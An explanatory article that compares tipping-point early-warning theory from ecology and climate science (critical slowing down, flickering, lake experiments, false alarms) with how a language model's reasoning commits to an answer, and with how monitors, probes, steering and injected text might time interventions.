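# Tipping points in a language model's reasoning: early warning signals and the timing of interventions

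## What is a tipping point in a model's reasoning?

A tipping point, as ecologists and climate scientists use the term, is a threshold at which a system shifts abruptly from one state to another. In a language model that reasons in text, the counterpart would be a word or sentence after which one final answer is so likely that the remaining text rarely changes it. If warning signs appear before the shift, a person or program overseeing the model could intervene just before it happens, which may work better than correcting the model at every word or repairing the answer afterwards.

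### A worked case

This example uses invented numbers. A trader sells a chair for 66 pounds and makes a 10 percent profit. What would the profit or loss have been at 63 pounds? The chair cost 60 pounds, so the right answer is a 5 percent profit. A language model is asked this question and told to think step by step. The working it writes before its answer is its chain of thought. The model correctly works out the cost price and continues, "Now we can calculate the".

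A model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it samples one, meaning it draws a token at random according to those probabilities. Here "profit" has a probability of 55 percent, "loss" has 40 percent, and all other tokens share 5 percent. The software draws "loss". The model then calculates a difference of 3 pounds, divides it by 60, and answers "5 percent loss".

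A researcher can see how much that one word mattered by resampling from a prefix. This means keeping the text up to a chosen point, having the model finish it many times, and counting how often it reaches each final answer.

| Text kept up to | 5% profit (right) | 5% loss (wrong) | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Now we can calculate the" | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| the same, plus "loss" | 8% | 88% | 4% |
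| one sentence later | 3% | 95% | 2% |
| just before the answer | 1% | 98% | 1% |

The 60 percent in the top row is an average over the possible next words, weighted by their probabilities. If continuations end correctly 95 percent of the time after "profit", 8 percent after "loss" and 90 percent after any other word, the average is 0.55 × 95 + 0.40 × 8 + 0.05 × 90, or about 60. Once the model draws a word, the chance of a correct ending becomes the percentage for that word.

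Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the software draws a token. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 would raise "profit" from 55 to about 65 percent. At 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so this model would have answered correctly. But taking the most likely token doesn't always prevent errors. *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) searched mathematical reasoning for single tokens that sharply lower the chance of a right answer. Depending on the model, 38 to 82 percent of those tokens were already the most likely choice at their position.

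The invented example is based on a real one. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) gave a small Llama model a similar question about the price of a book. At the 114th token, again the word "loss", most of the probability moved from the correct answer, "3% profit", to "3% loss". Changing the model's internal state to steer it towards the correct answer worked fairly often before that word and almost never after it. The experiment shows that such shifts occur, but it covered only four questions, all chosen because the model was unsure of them, so it provides little evidence of how common the shifts are.

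### Outcome distributions and commitment

Each row of the table is an outcome distribution, meaning the probability of each possible final answer or behaviour given the text generated so far. The method goes back to *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), in which Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues resampled at every token of an answer, tried each alternative token with a probability of at least 5 percent, and weighted the resulting answers by how likely each path was. A token or sentence at which the outcome distribution changes abruptly is called a forking point. It is easy to see why the word "loss" would be one, but others found in GPT-3.5 were as seemingly unimportant as an opening bracket.

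Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p summed over the options, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is 0 bits when one option is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. In the worked case, the entropy of the outcome distribution falls from 1.16 to 0.64 bits at the word "loss". Much of the literature instead uses the entropy of the next-token distribution, because the model already computes those probabilities at every step of generation. But next-token entropy is only loosely related to the outcome. For example, it is high when a model is about equally likely to write "so" or "therefore", though the answer will usually be the same either way.

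Commitment is the state in which one outcome has become highly probable and stays so if nobody intervenes. The second condition matters because a run with a low chance of success at one moment has not necessarily settled on failure. Of the 358 reasoning traces in which Ko and colleagues found at least one sharp drop, 32.4 percent still reached the correct answer, in one example because the model wrote "But wait" and redid its arithmetic.

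Formal definitions require this persistence. For yes/no questions, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, date commitment to the first token at which the eventual answer has a projected probability of at least 88 percent and after which it keeps the lead until it appears in the text. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applies a similar rule to arithmetic, where an early correct answer does not count if any later one is incorrect. The rationale is that information about an answer can be available in a model well before the model settles on that answer. Both rules depend on the rest of the run, so someone watching live can see the probability reach 88 percent but has to guess whether the answer will keep its lead. The arithmetic rule counts only correct answers, whereas Zhang and colleagues track whichever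 answer the model eventually gives. In eight runs of one task, the model committed to a wrong answer.

Another way to follow an answer as it forms is to cut off the chain of thought and make the model answer immediately. This takes less compute than resampling. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, do this after every sentence. A forced answer depends only on the reasoning so far, while resampling also takes into account the reasoning still to come. Early in a hard problem, the forced answer may be a guess even though nine in ten full runs from that point would end correctly, so the two methods can place commitment at different points in the same text.

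Resampling also takes a lot of compute and gives noisy estimates. For a 200-token answer, 30 continuations from every position, averaging 100 tokens each, come to 600,000 tokens. The original forking-paths experiments used about a million per answer. Even then, 30 continuations estimate a true 60 percent with a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the curve fluctuates even where the underlying probabilities stay the same. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) found in *Forking Fast* that most of this noise disappears with hundreds of continuations per position, leaving smooth stretches broken by occasional sharp forks. Any warning signal that relies on fluctuations must account for sampling noise, because part of the apparent instability may come from the measurement. The practical gains from resampling are also unclear so far, and *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026), which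 follows the full distribution over answers in sixteen models, leaves them as an open question.

### Detecting, predicting and redirecting

Monitoring a model in use requires a method that takes less compute. One candidate is to read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally at each token. A probe is a small classifier, often a weighted sum, that researchers train to predict some property from the activations, such as whether the run will end in a wrong answer.

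The usual metric for a probe is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (also written AUROC). It is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen run that did not fail. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1.

The AUC of whole runs does not measure when a monitor raises its score. Suppose one monitor raises its score right after the word "loss" and another only when the model has written "5 percent loss" as its answer. If both do so on every bad run and on no good one, both have an AUC of 1, but only the first leaves time to intervene before the answer. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, which studies responses that fall into endless repetition. Every such response ran to the length limit, so a rule that checked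 only whether a response had reached the limit got an almost perfect AUC, though it could never give early warning. To fix this, they mark the token at which the failure begins and count alarms before and after it separately.

Whether a monitor can detect commitment is therefore a separate question from whether it can predict commitment. Prediction needs a positive lead time, which is the number of tokens or steps between the warning and the commitment. Randomness also limits prediction. In the worked case, the runs that will go right and the runs that will go wrong have the same text and activations up to "Now we can calculate the". Only the random draw separates them, and no monitor can detect its result in advance. At that point, a monitor could report at most that a fork is close and that the odds are 60 to 36. When earlier text has already tilted the odds, a monitor has more information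 to use. A monitor may thus be able to warn that commitment is near in cases where it cannot warn that the answer will be wrong.

Detecting wrong reasoning does not guarantee being able to redirect it. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that recognised wrong reasoning in a small Qwen model with an AUC of 0.95 from the finished text and 0.79 from the first step alone. They then tried to use this signal to improve the model's answers. Pushing activations away from the "error" direction raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, choosing among several attempts by probe score did worse than a majority vote, and asking the model to retry lowered accuracy by 3 points. Blending in activations from a correct run reduced the smaller model's accuracy to zero at one setting. The experiment tested only four methods on two models,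 and the retries came only after a complete answer, so it does not show what an earlier intervention might have done.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found that the method of intervention also matters. Their model chose moves in a grid world. When they added a sentence asserting that its second-choice move was correct, the model switched to that move in every case where its confidence was below 70 percent, and in 62.5 percent of cases where its confidence was 95 percent or more. Adding a direction to the model's activations produced the intended move 3.6 percent of the time, no better than adding a random direction, although a readout of the same activations tracked how decided the model was. They demanded the move directly after the added sentence, so some of the switches might not have survived further reasoning.

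### What an overseer could do, and when

The simplest intervention is to inject text, such as a hint, a correction or a request to check the last step. How well this works can depend on how the text is delivered. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), text placed inside the model's reasoning helped little more than regenerating without it, but the same text sent as a new user message led to a correct continuation substantially more often.

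Steering means adding a chosen direction to the model's activations to change its behaviour. A common way to find the direction is to average the activations from runs that ended in the desired outcome and subtract the average from runs that did not. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) defines the operation as h′ = h + m·α·v, where h is the activation at a token, v is the direction, α is the strength, and m is 1 when steering is on and 0 when it is off. Uniform steering sets m to 1 at every token. A gate is a rule for when to set m to 1, and the budget is the fraction of tokens at which it may do so.

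An overseer can also cut the text back to an earlier point and regenerate from there. This works best when the overseer has an accurate idea of where the reasoning went wrong. Ko and colleagues tested this on failed runs of Llama-3.1-8B on school-level mathematics. When they regenerated from just before the first harmful token, a single try gave a correct answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent when they kept that token. Last, the overseer can stop the run, which prevents a harmful action but loses any useful work the model would still have done.

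Timing these interventions matters partly because every injected message and regenerated passage uses computation, and checking at each token multiplies the amount. Steering also lowers the quality of the text because it moves activations away from the range the model met in training. Eshraghi and colleagues argue that this displacement accumulates over a long answer, even though many of the steered tokens already fitted the target behaviour. Steering fewer tokens reduces the damage but usually weakens the effect as well. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) makes this trade-off adjustable by steering each token with a fixed probability, regardless of what the token is. A method that uses information about the text to decide when to steer would have to perform better than this random selection.

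Even a monitor with a good AUC can raise more false alarms than justified ones. If 50 of 1,000 runs are heading for failure, a monitor that catches 80 percent of them and also sets off an alarm on 5 percent of the healthy runs will raise 40 justified alarms and about 48 false ones. Each false alarm means intervening in a run that was going well. De Negri and colleagues therefore fix a false-alarm budget, the largest share of healthy responses that may trigger an alarm, before measuring how early the warnings come. Intervening very early would also disturb healthy runs, since at the start of the chair problem most runs would have ended correctly without help.

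An overseer therefore lacks a statistic that takes little compute to calculate and that changes shortly before the model commits but seldom at other times. Ecology and climate science offer two candidates, variance and autocorrelation (the correlation of a series with its own past). According to the review *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025), both rise in many natural systems as an abrupt shift approaches. The hypothesis to test is that some measurable series in a model's generation, such as its token entropy or its outcome distribution, behaves the same way before the model commits. The signs can come late even when a tipping point certainly exists. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) describes systems in which they emerge only very close to the threshold.

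## Why do some systems slow down or flicker before they shift, and how reliable is the warning?

Weather, harvests and chance events constantly disturb a lake or a fish stock, and internal feedbacks pull it back towards its usual state. When those feedbacks weaken, the system recovers more slowly, so the effects of successive disturbances pile up. Ecologists call this critical slowing down, and it is the usual explanation for why variance and autocorrelation rise before some abrupt shifts. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviewed existing work on such signs from several fields and suggested that the same ones might warn of shifts in ecosystems, financial markets and the climate. The idea is appealing because researchers can look for these signs without a detailed model of the system.

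### Slowing down in a simple model

The standard model of a tipping point is the equation

dx/dt = r − x² + noise.

Here x is the state of the system, dx/dt is how fast it changes, r is an outside condition that slowly worsens, and the noise consists of small random pushes of strength σ. Without the noise, x stops changing when x² = r, so for any positive r there are two resting points, √r and −√r. Just above √r, x² is larger than r and x falls, while just below it x rises, so the system returns to √r after a small push. The point at −√r is unstable, and a system that drops below it keeps falling. As r shrinks, the two points move towards each other, and at r = 0 they meet and disappear. This is called a fold bifurcation, where a bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of a system's resting points.

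To find the speed of recovery, write x as √r + y, where y is a small deviation from the stable point. Then

dy/dt = r − (√r + y)² = −2√r·y − y².

When the deviation y is small, y² is negligible, and y shrinks at the rate k = 2√r. After time t, a fraction e^(−kt) of it remains. As r approaches 0, so does k, and deviations take longer to fade.

Both warning signs follow from k. The noise adds σ² to the variance of x per unit of time, while recovery removes 2k times the current variance. These balance when the variance is σ²/(2k). For the autocorrelation, suppose someone measures x at intervals of Δt. By the next measurement a fraction e^(−kΔt) of any deviation is left, together with new noise that has nothing to do with the old deviation. The lag-1 autocorrelation is therefore e^(−kΔt). Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point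 Early Warning Signals*, derive equivalent formulas for a system that fluctuates slightly around a stable resting point. With Δt = 0.5 and constant noise, they give these values:

| r | Stable point √r | Recovery rate k | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance relative to r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.61 | 2 |
| 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.74 | 3.3 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.82 | 5 |
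| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 10 |

As r falls from 1 to 0.04, the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.82 and the variance grows fivefold. Much of the rise comes late. If r falls at a constant speed, the variance doubles only after three quarters of the time to the tipping point has passed.

An analyst normally calculates both statistics in a rolling window of the most recent measurements. Short windows give noisy results. The standard error of an autocorrelation a, estimated from n measurements, is roughly √((1 − a²)/n). With 100 measurements per window, the values at r = 1 and r = 0.04 would be 0.37 ± 0.09 and 0.82 ± 0.06, which are easy to tell apart, but the values at r = 0.09 and r = 0.04 would be hard to distinguish. The analyst also has to subtract the slow drift of the stable point, from 1 to 0.2 in this example, because it would otherwise inflate both statistics.

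Autocorrelation also depends on the interval between measurements. At Δt = 5, it would rise only from almost 0 to 0.14 in the same example. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, therefore treat the recovery rate as the more fundamental measure, since it does not depend on this interval. They estimate it from the autocorrelation *a* as k = −ln(a)/Δt.

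### Shifts without slowing, and slowing without a shift

A system can also tip while its resting state is still stable. Chekroun and Lucarini (2026), in *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems*, sort abrupt shifts by their cause. The model above, with r falling slowly to zero, shows bifurcation-induced tipping, in which the stable state disappears. This is the kind for which theory predicts critical slowing down.

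In noise-induced tipping, a chance run of pushes carries the system out of a state that is still stable. In the model, r could stay at 0.25 forever and x would still eventually drop below −√r. Because r doesn't change, neither does k, so the variance and autocorrelation shouldn't trend upwards beforehand. The system is like a ball in a valley, with a ridge at the unstable point. The ridge is (4/3)r^(3/2) higher than the valley floor, and the average wait for an escape grows roughly exponentially with that height divided by σ². As r falls from 1 to 0.04, the recovery rate drops fivefold but the height of the ridge drops 125-fold, so slowing down and the risk of escape are related in this model but change at very different rates.

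Rate-induced tipping happens when conditions change too fast for the system to follow. For example, the stable point moves if we replace x² in the equation with (x − L)² and let L increase at speed v. For any fixed L, the system has a stable point at L + √r and recovers at the same rate, 2√r. But the distance y = x − L obeys dy/dt = r − v − y², which has no resting point once v exceeds r. With r = 1, the system keeps up when L moves at a speed of 0.5 and falls behind permanently at 1.5. If the speed jumps from 0.5 to 1.5, the system tips without gradually losing stability first. Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*, give this as one reason why the classical signs may fail for such shifts. A single large shock, which Chekroun and Lucarini list as a separate type, can also tip a system that has not weakened beforehand.

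These causes often combine. Le Penru, Bury and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prospects for Acoustically Monitoring Ecosystem Tipping Points* that as a state loses stability, an ordinary disturbance becomes more likely to push the system out of it. So slowing down can indicate a higher risk even if noise causes the final shift.

Slowing can also occur when no abrupt shift is coming. Le Penru and colleagues compare two versions of a population that people harvest at an increasing rate. If the total catch levels off when the population is large, the population eventually collapses abruptly. If the catch stays proportional to the population, it declines smoothly to extinction. The recovery rate approaches zero in both versions. To predict an abrupt shift, an observer who sees slowing therefore also needs evidence that the system has another stable state to jump to.

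### Flickering between two states

Flickering needs two stable states that exist at the same time. The equation above has only one, and a system that escapes from it never comes back, so it cannot produce flickering. Clarke and colleagues use a model that has two stable states for some values of μ, dx/dt = x − x³/3 − μ, again with added noise. At μ = 0, the stable states are at about 1.73 and −1.73, with an unstable point between them at 0. As μ increases, the upper stable state and the unstable point move closer together, and they merge when μ reaches 2/3.

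The warning signs depend on how strong the noise is. If it is weak, x stays near the upper state until that state has almost disappeared, so an observer sees slowing down followed by one jump. If it is strong enough to carry x across the middle in both directions, x starts switching between the states well before the upper one disappears, then spends more and more of its time in the lower one. With strong noise, the variance rises mainly because x visits two distant values, so the formula σ²/(2k), which assumes small fluctuations around a single state, no longer applies.

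*Echoes Before Collapse* (Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch, 2025) describes flickering in two natural settings. The body temperature of edible dormice switches back and forth shortly before they begin to hibernate. Potassium in sediment from the Chew Bahir basin in southern Ethiopia, a measure of dryness, shows a flickering phase before the African Humid Period ended and the region became arid. Flickering is more direct evidence of a second state than slowing down is, because a flickering system has already entered that state. If the second state is harmful, the harm may therefore have begun by the time the warning appears.

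### What the theory assumes

The formulas hold when conditions change much more slowly than the system recovers, the system fluctuates around a resting state, the noise stays steady, and the measured variable reflects the part of the system that is slowing down. A language model writing an answer may not meet any of these requirements.

Clarke and colleagues express the requirement for slow change as the ratio of the system's response time to the time over which conditions change. This ratio must be small for the system to stay close to its resting state and for observers to have time to collect enough data. For current climate change, they took conditions to change over 50 years. Their rough estimates of the ratio are 20 to 300 for the Greenland ice sheet and 0.3 to 6 for the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. The lowest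 estimate for any of the six systems they list is 0.1.

When conditions change quickly, researchers can instead compare many places at one moment. Each place serves as a separate copy of the system, and the variance across places replaces the variance over time. In Clarke and colleagues' simulations, this method gave reliable warnings even under rapid change, provided the places influenced one another only weakly. When the links were strong, the warning disappeared. They suggest the method could suit forests, where the links are relatively weak.

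Measuring the wrong variable can hide a warning completely. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, described simple ecological models in which the most common warning signs do not appear before a collapse. A system with several variables recovers from a disturbance at different speeds in different directions, and recovery may be slowing in only one of them. A measurement that barely registers changes in that direction will show little of the warning.

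In *Anticipating critical transitions in multidimensional systems driven by time- and state-dependent noise*, Morr, Riechers and colleagues (2024) describe a model of ocean plankton in which the prey population was losing stability, but the statistics of the predator population did not show it. Researchers often reduce many measurements to one by choosing the combination with the largest variance, which in this model would have consisted almost entirely of the predators. Boerlijst and colleagues add that choosing the right variable requires detailed knowledge of the approaching bifurcation, which researchers often get only after the collapse.

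### Experiments on whole lakes

Some of the strongest field evidence comes from lakes where researchers deliberately caused a shift. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in a lake dominated by small plankton-eating fish. The lake held 39 adult largemouth bass, which eat those fish. The team added 12 more bass in 2008 and 30 in 2009, and the bass bred, producing about 1,281 young by late August 2009. A nearby lake already dominated by bass served as a reference. By August 2010 the two lakes had similar numbers of plankton-eating fish and similar amounts of plankton.

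The team measured chlorophyll, which indicates the amount of algae, and calculated its variance and autocorrelation over the previous 28 days. In the manipulated lake, the variance was high for most of 2009 and early 2010. The autocorrelation was close to one for about five weeks from late June 2009, and again until late July 2010. These signs appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. The reference lake had the same weather, so weather is unlikely to explain the difference.

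The signs appeared while the food web was already reorganising, so they gave advance notice of the change's completion but not of its start. The experiment manipulated only one lake, and Carpenter and colleagues say they created ideal conditions for detection by adding the fish slowly, sampling often and using a reference lake for comparison. They did not identify the mechanism behind the shift, though a statistical test detected nonlinear behaviour only in the manipulated lake. The result supports the claim that the signs can appear in a real ecosystem, but does not indicate how often they would appear in ordinary monitoring.

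A later experiment used fertiliser to cause an algal bloom. Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017), in *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, found that the variance between locations and the correlation between neighbouring locations changed as theory predicts before the bloom. They found no such changes in a lake without added nutrients.

In *Reversal Of A Cyanobacterial Bloom In Response To Early Warnings* (2017), Michael Pace and colleagues then tested whether they could intervene successfully in response to a warning. They gradually added nutrients to one lake, left a second alone and enriched a third continuously. They set limits for the warning statistics in advance and stopped adding nutrients to the first lake when its statistics exceeded them. According to the University of Virginia, algal growth in that lake then declined quickly and the lake came to resemble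 the one without added nutrients, while a large bloom formed in the continuously enriched lake. The warnings came more than two weeks before the bloom.

Setting the limits in advance makes this a stronger test than a search through old records. The experiment shows that a warning can come early enough for a fast intervention to work. But no lake had its nutrients cut at a different time, so the experiment does not show whether stopping the supply a week earlier or later would have worked just as well. Pace, quoted in *Scientists develop method to warn of toxic algae blooms before they develop* (2016), said it would be better to reduce nutrients from the start than to rely on warnings.

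### Warnings that come too late

A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. Reinette Biggs, Stephen Carpenter and William Brock studied this in 2009 with a model of a fishery. In the model, large fish eat smaller fish, and the smaller fish eat the young of the large ones. Either group can therefore dominate and keep the other's numbers low. Too much angling can tip the lake towards the smaller fish, and so can building along the shore, which removes the fallen trees where young fish hide.

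The two causes left very different amounts of time to respond. Environmental Research Web's *Spotting early warnings of ecosystem collapse* (2009) reports that cutting angling 10 years into the shift could still prevent a permanent change, but shoreline restoration had to start at least 45 years before the shift began. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Turning back from the brink* (2010) explains that the warning statistics rose strongly only once the shift was under way. That was early enough for a cut in angling to work, if managers acted at once, but usually far too late for shoreline restoration.

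These figures come from one model, but the reasoning applies more widely. A warning has to come early enough to leave time to notice it, decide on a response and have that response take effect. Like a cut in angling, adding text to a language model's reasoning can take effect quickly, from the next token, but there may be only a few tokens left before the shift. Biggs and colleagues suggested that researchers should define the level of a statistic at which managers must act, because waiting to confirm a rising trend uses up the time available.

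### Selection and false alarms

Much of the historical evidence comes from records that researchers chose because they already knew a shift had occurred. One example is Dakos and colleagues' analysis of eight ancient climate changes. *Resilience and Resource Management* cites it among the main real-world tests, and Le Penru and colleagues list it among the studies showing that warning signs preceded past climate shifts.

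Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings objected in 2012 that this selection can create the pattern researchers are looking for. They simulated systems that could tip only by chance and kept just the runs that did. The usual statistics then gave more false positives than they should have. In the model above, x escapes from a stable state only after a run of pushes in the same direction, so a record that ends in an escape is likely to contain a large and lasting deviation shortly before its end. That deviation raises both the variance and the autocorrelation, even though k has not changed.

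Boettiger and Hastings called this the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of the evidence given guilt with the probability of guilt given the evidence. Here, the mistake is to treat the share of collapses that followed a warning as the share of warnings that were followed by a collapse. They noted that replicated experiments avoid the problem. The lake experiments avoid part of it because the researchers chose the lakes before anyone knew the outcome, but each experiment had only one lake per treatment.

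Tests outside such experiments have been less encouraging. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* reports no sign of an approaching transition in either bird population. It also points out that a manager, unlike someone analysing an old record, does not know whether a crash is coming, which makes the absence of a sign hard to interpret. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* is also discouraging, even though lakes provided the best experimental results, probably partly because the experimenters controlled the conditions so carefully.

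False alarms have several causes. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identified classes of systems that always produce the warning signs but never have a critical transition. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* found that rising variability preceded every known financial crash in the study, but seven other strong increases led to no crash. The markets did not show critical slowing down, so something else must have caused the variability to rise.

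The random pushes may have become stronger. The variance is σ²/(2k), so doubling σ quadruples it even if the system is as stable as before. Changing noise can also hide a real approach to a tipping point. Suppose r falls from 1 to 0.04 in the model while σ falls from 0.2 to 0.06. The variance drops from 0.01 to 0.0045, although the system has moved much closer to the threshold. Morr and colleagues used the same equation and the same change in noise, and found cases in which the variance fell while the autocorrelation rose, so an observer who required both to rise would have missed the warning.

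The autocorrelation is safer here because its formula does not contain σ, but it relies on each push being independent of the last. If the pushes become more persistent, as when a run of warm years replaces weather that varies from year to year, the autocorrelation can rise without any loss of stability. Morr and colleagues propose estimating the recovery rate and the noise separately from the data. In their simulations, this method correctly identified the loss of stability when the variance was misleading. But it needs a lot of data. In the test on this equation, each window contained 1,000 measurements.

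### Can the signs date a collapse?

The best-known attempt to predict the date of a shift from warning signs concerns the Atlantic overturning circulation. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used sea surface temperatures to estimate that the circulation would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95 percent range from 2025 to 2095. Ben-Yami and colleagues replied in 2024 that the uncertainties in the data and the assumptions were too large for such predictions.

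The method uses the fact that k = 2√r for a fold bifurcation, so k² = 4r. If r falls at a constant speed, k² falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the tipping point. An analyst can therefore estimate k from the autocorrelation in successive windows, draw a line through the values of k² and extend it to zero.

An error of less than 10% in one estimate of the recovery rate can move the predicted date of a shift by decades. Suppose, as an invented example, that the recovery rate k was 1.4 per year twenty years ago and is 1.2 now. Then k² has fallen from 1.96 to 1.44, and a straight line through those values reaches zero in about 55 years. If the current rate is really 1.3, the line reaches zero in about 125 years. If it is 1.1, the line reaches zero in about 32 years.

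A longer record would reduce this error, but the line might still not continue. Ashwin and colleagues show in simulations that the extrapolation can work well when conditions worsen steadily and the system passes through a fold. They also show that it can fail if the outside condition stops worsening or reverses, if the system is still too far from the threshold for the straight line to apply, or if a different part of the system eventually loses stability. A good fit to past data doesn't rule out any of these. Ashwin and colleagues recommend predicting instead whether the system will tip within a fixed period, then testing that prediction on simulated runs that tip and runs that do not.

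Warnings can also come late in chains of linked systems. If a slow system tips and drives a faster one over its own threshold, conditions for the faster system suddenly start changing much more quickly. Ashwin and colleagues found that a warning for the faster system may then appear only while the slow one is already tipping.

The dispute over the Atlantic circulation is therefore partly about whether it has become less stable and partly about whether anyone can extrapolate that decline. Clarke and colleagues' ratio of 0.3 to 6 raises a further doubt, because the usual theory applies only when the ratio is well below one. Evidence of declining stability would be a reason for concern even if no one could use it to predict the date of a shift.

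### Learned detectors and recent theory

Researchers have begun to train neural networks to recognise an approaching shift from the overall shape of a record. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues trained one on 2,000 simulated series that flicker and 2,000 that do not, then tested it on six other simulated systems. In some test runs, the system flickered as it approached a tipping point. In the null cases, which should not trigger an alarm, conditions stayed constant but the noise grew and then subsided during the middle third of the run.

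Variance alone had an AUC near 0.5 in most of the six systems, while the network scored much higher in all six. The null cases were deliberately difficult, because variance rises in them too. The result therefore shows that variance cannot distinguish flickering from a temporary increase in noise, but not how well it would do against quieter records.

The evidence from real data is weaker. The network detected flickering in the Ethiopian sediment and two dormouse records, but missed it in two other dormouse records. All five records ended in a transition, so they can't be used to estimate how often the network would raise a false alarm in nature. The researchers also had to lengthen the records to fit the network by filling in values between the measurements, which makes neighbouring values more alike.

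TipPFN, a more general detector by Sevinchan and colleagues, learned from about 3.7 million simulated tasks. It reads a record of one system, plus up to three earlier records of the same system if available, and estimates how far the system is from its threshold, from 1 (far away) to 0 (at the threshold). In a benchmark covering climate, engineering and biology, it detected shifts earlier and more accurately on average than the classical statistics and earlier learned detectors. All its training examples involved a loss of stability, but Sevinchan and colleagues report that it also works on other types of tipping. If noise alone drives a shift, though, any detector could at most estimate how exposed the system is to such a shift.

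Chekroun and Lucarini studied false alarms in a mathematical model with two variables, where a disturbance can grow for a while before it dies away. One parameter controls how much the disturbance grows but doesn't change either of the model's recovery rates. When they slowly increased this parameter, the variance rose about a thousandfold and the lag-1 autocorrelation reached 0.9997. The record looked more alarming than one from a system that is really approaching a fold, although this system was no closer to losing stability.

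They propose a check that compares two estimates of the system's recovery time. The first is the actual decay time of its slowest component. The second is the variance divided by the rate at which noise adds to it. The index is the second estimate divided by the first. For the model at the start, the second estimate is σ²/(2k) divided by σ²/2, or 1/k, which is also the actual decay time, so the index is 1. They prove that the index cannot exceed 1 in systems whose random fluctuations look the same forwards and backwards in time, so a higher value indicates this kind of temporary growth. A value of 1 or less does not by itself confirm that a threshold is near.

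The same work separates slowing down from the risk of escape. Chekroun and Lucarini measure recovery alone by mathematically excluding the paths on which the system leaves its current state. They use the paths that do leave to find the escape rate and the likely destination. The distinction matters for monitoring because slowing and occasional jumps between states both produce long-lasting correlations, and a single autocorrelation calculated over the whole record combines the two.

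*Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026) applies a similar distinction to a simple model of the Earth's climate that can be either warm, as today, or almost entirely frozen. As the warm climate approached its tipping point, several recovery rates fell together. Unusually cold years also became less limited in how cold they could get and more likely to cluster, while unusually warm years changed less. This difference showed which way the climate was likely to tip, which neither variance nor autocorrelation can show. But a small change in how the model represents the reflection of sunlight in a narrow band created two more fold bifurcations. Slightly different versions of a model can therefore have different numbers of tipping points, and so give different estimates of how close the nearest one is.

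## When does a language model commit to an answer?

To test whether a warning signal comes before commitment, researchers have to determine when the model commits. They have done this by resampling continuations from each point in the text, by cutting the reasoning short and forcing an answer, and by reading the answer from the model's activations. These methods can place the commitment at very different points in the same text, so whether a signal comes before it may depend on the method used.

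### Resampling from every position

In forking-paths experiments published in 2024, Bigelow and colleagues estimated the outcome distribution at each token of GPT-3.5's answers. To find abrupt changes, they reduced each distribution to one number, its distance from the distribution at the first token. They then fitted a statistical model that divides the series of distances into straight segments and estimates how many breaks it contains.

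In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia" and nearly all the probability moved to Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. The model then supported this answer by placing her in a film she did not appear in.

The share of questions with at least one clear break ranged from 0 percent for tracking coin flips to 63 percent for joining the last letters of names. It was 27 percent for school mathematics and 43 percent for multiple-choice exam questions. Each figure comes from about 30 questions and one model. In most answers without a break, one outcome was highly likely throughout, so there was no tipping point to predict.

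Some of the movement in these curves is noise from using too few continuations. Bigelow and colleagues measured this noise in *Forking Fast*. They generated 1.77 billion tokens with two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 multiple-choice questions, drawing 200 continuations for each likely next token. For two questions, they drew 1,000 continuations per position, divided them into separate groups and compared the groups' estimates. If the continuations are independent draws from a fixed distribution (multinomial sampling), the difference between two estimates should shrink in proportion to 1/√S, where S is the number of continuations, which gives a slope of −0.5 on logarithmic axes. The measured slope was −0.49, so sampling noise explains almost all of the jitter.

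The size of this noise also depends on the outcome distribution. If a share p of continuations ends in one answer, the noise in the estimate has a variance of p(1 − p)/S. With S = 30 continuations, that is 0.003 when p is 90 percent and 0.0083 when p is 50 percent. The variance would therefore almost triple if p drifted slowly from 90 to 50 percent, even without any critical slowing down.

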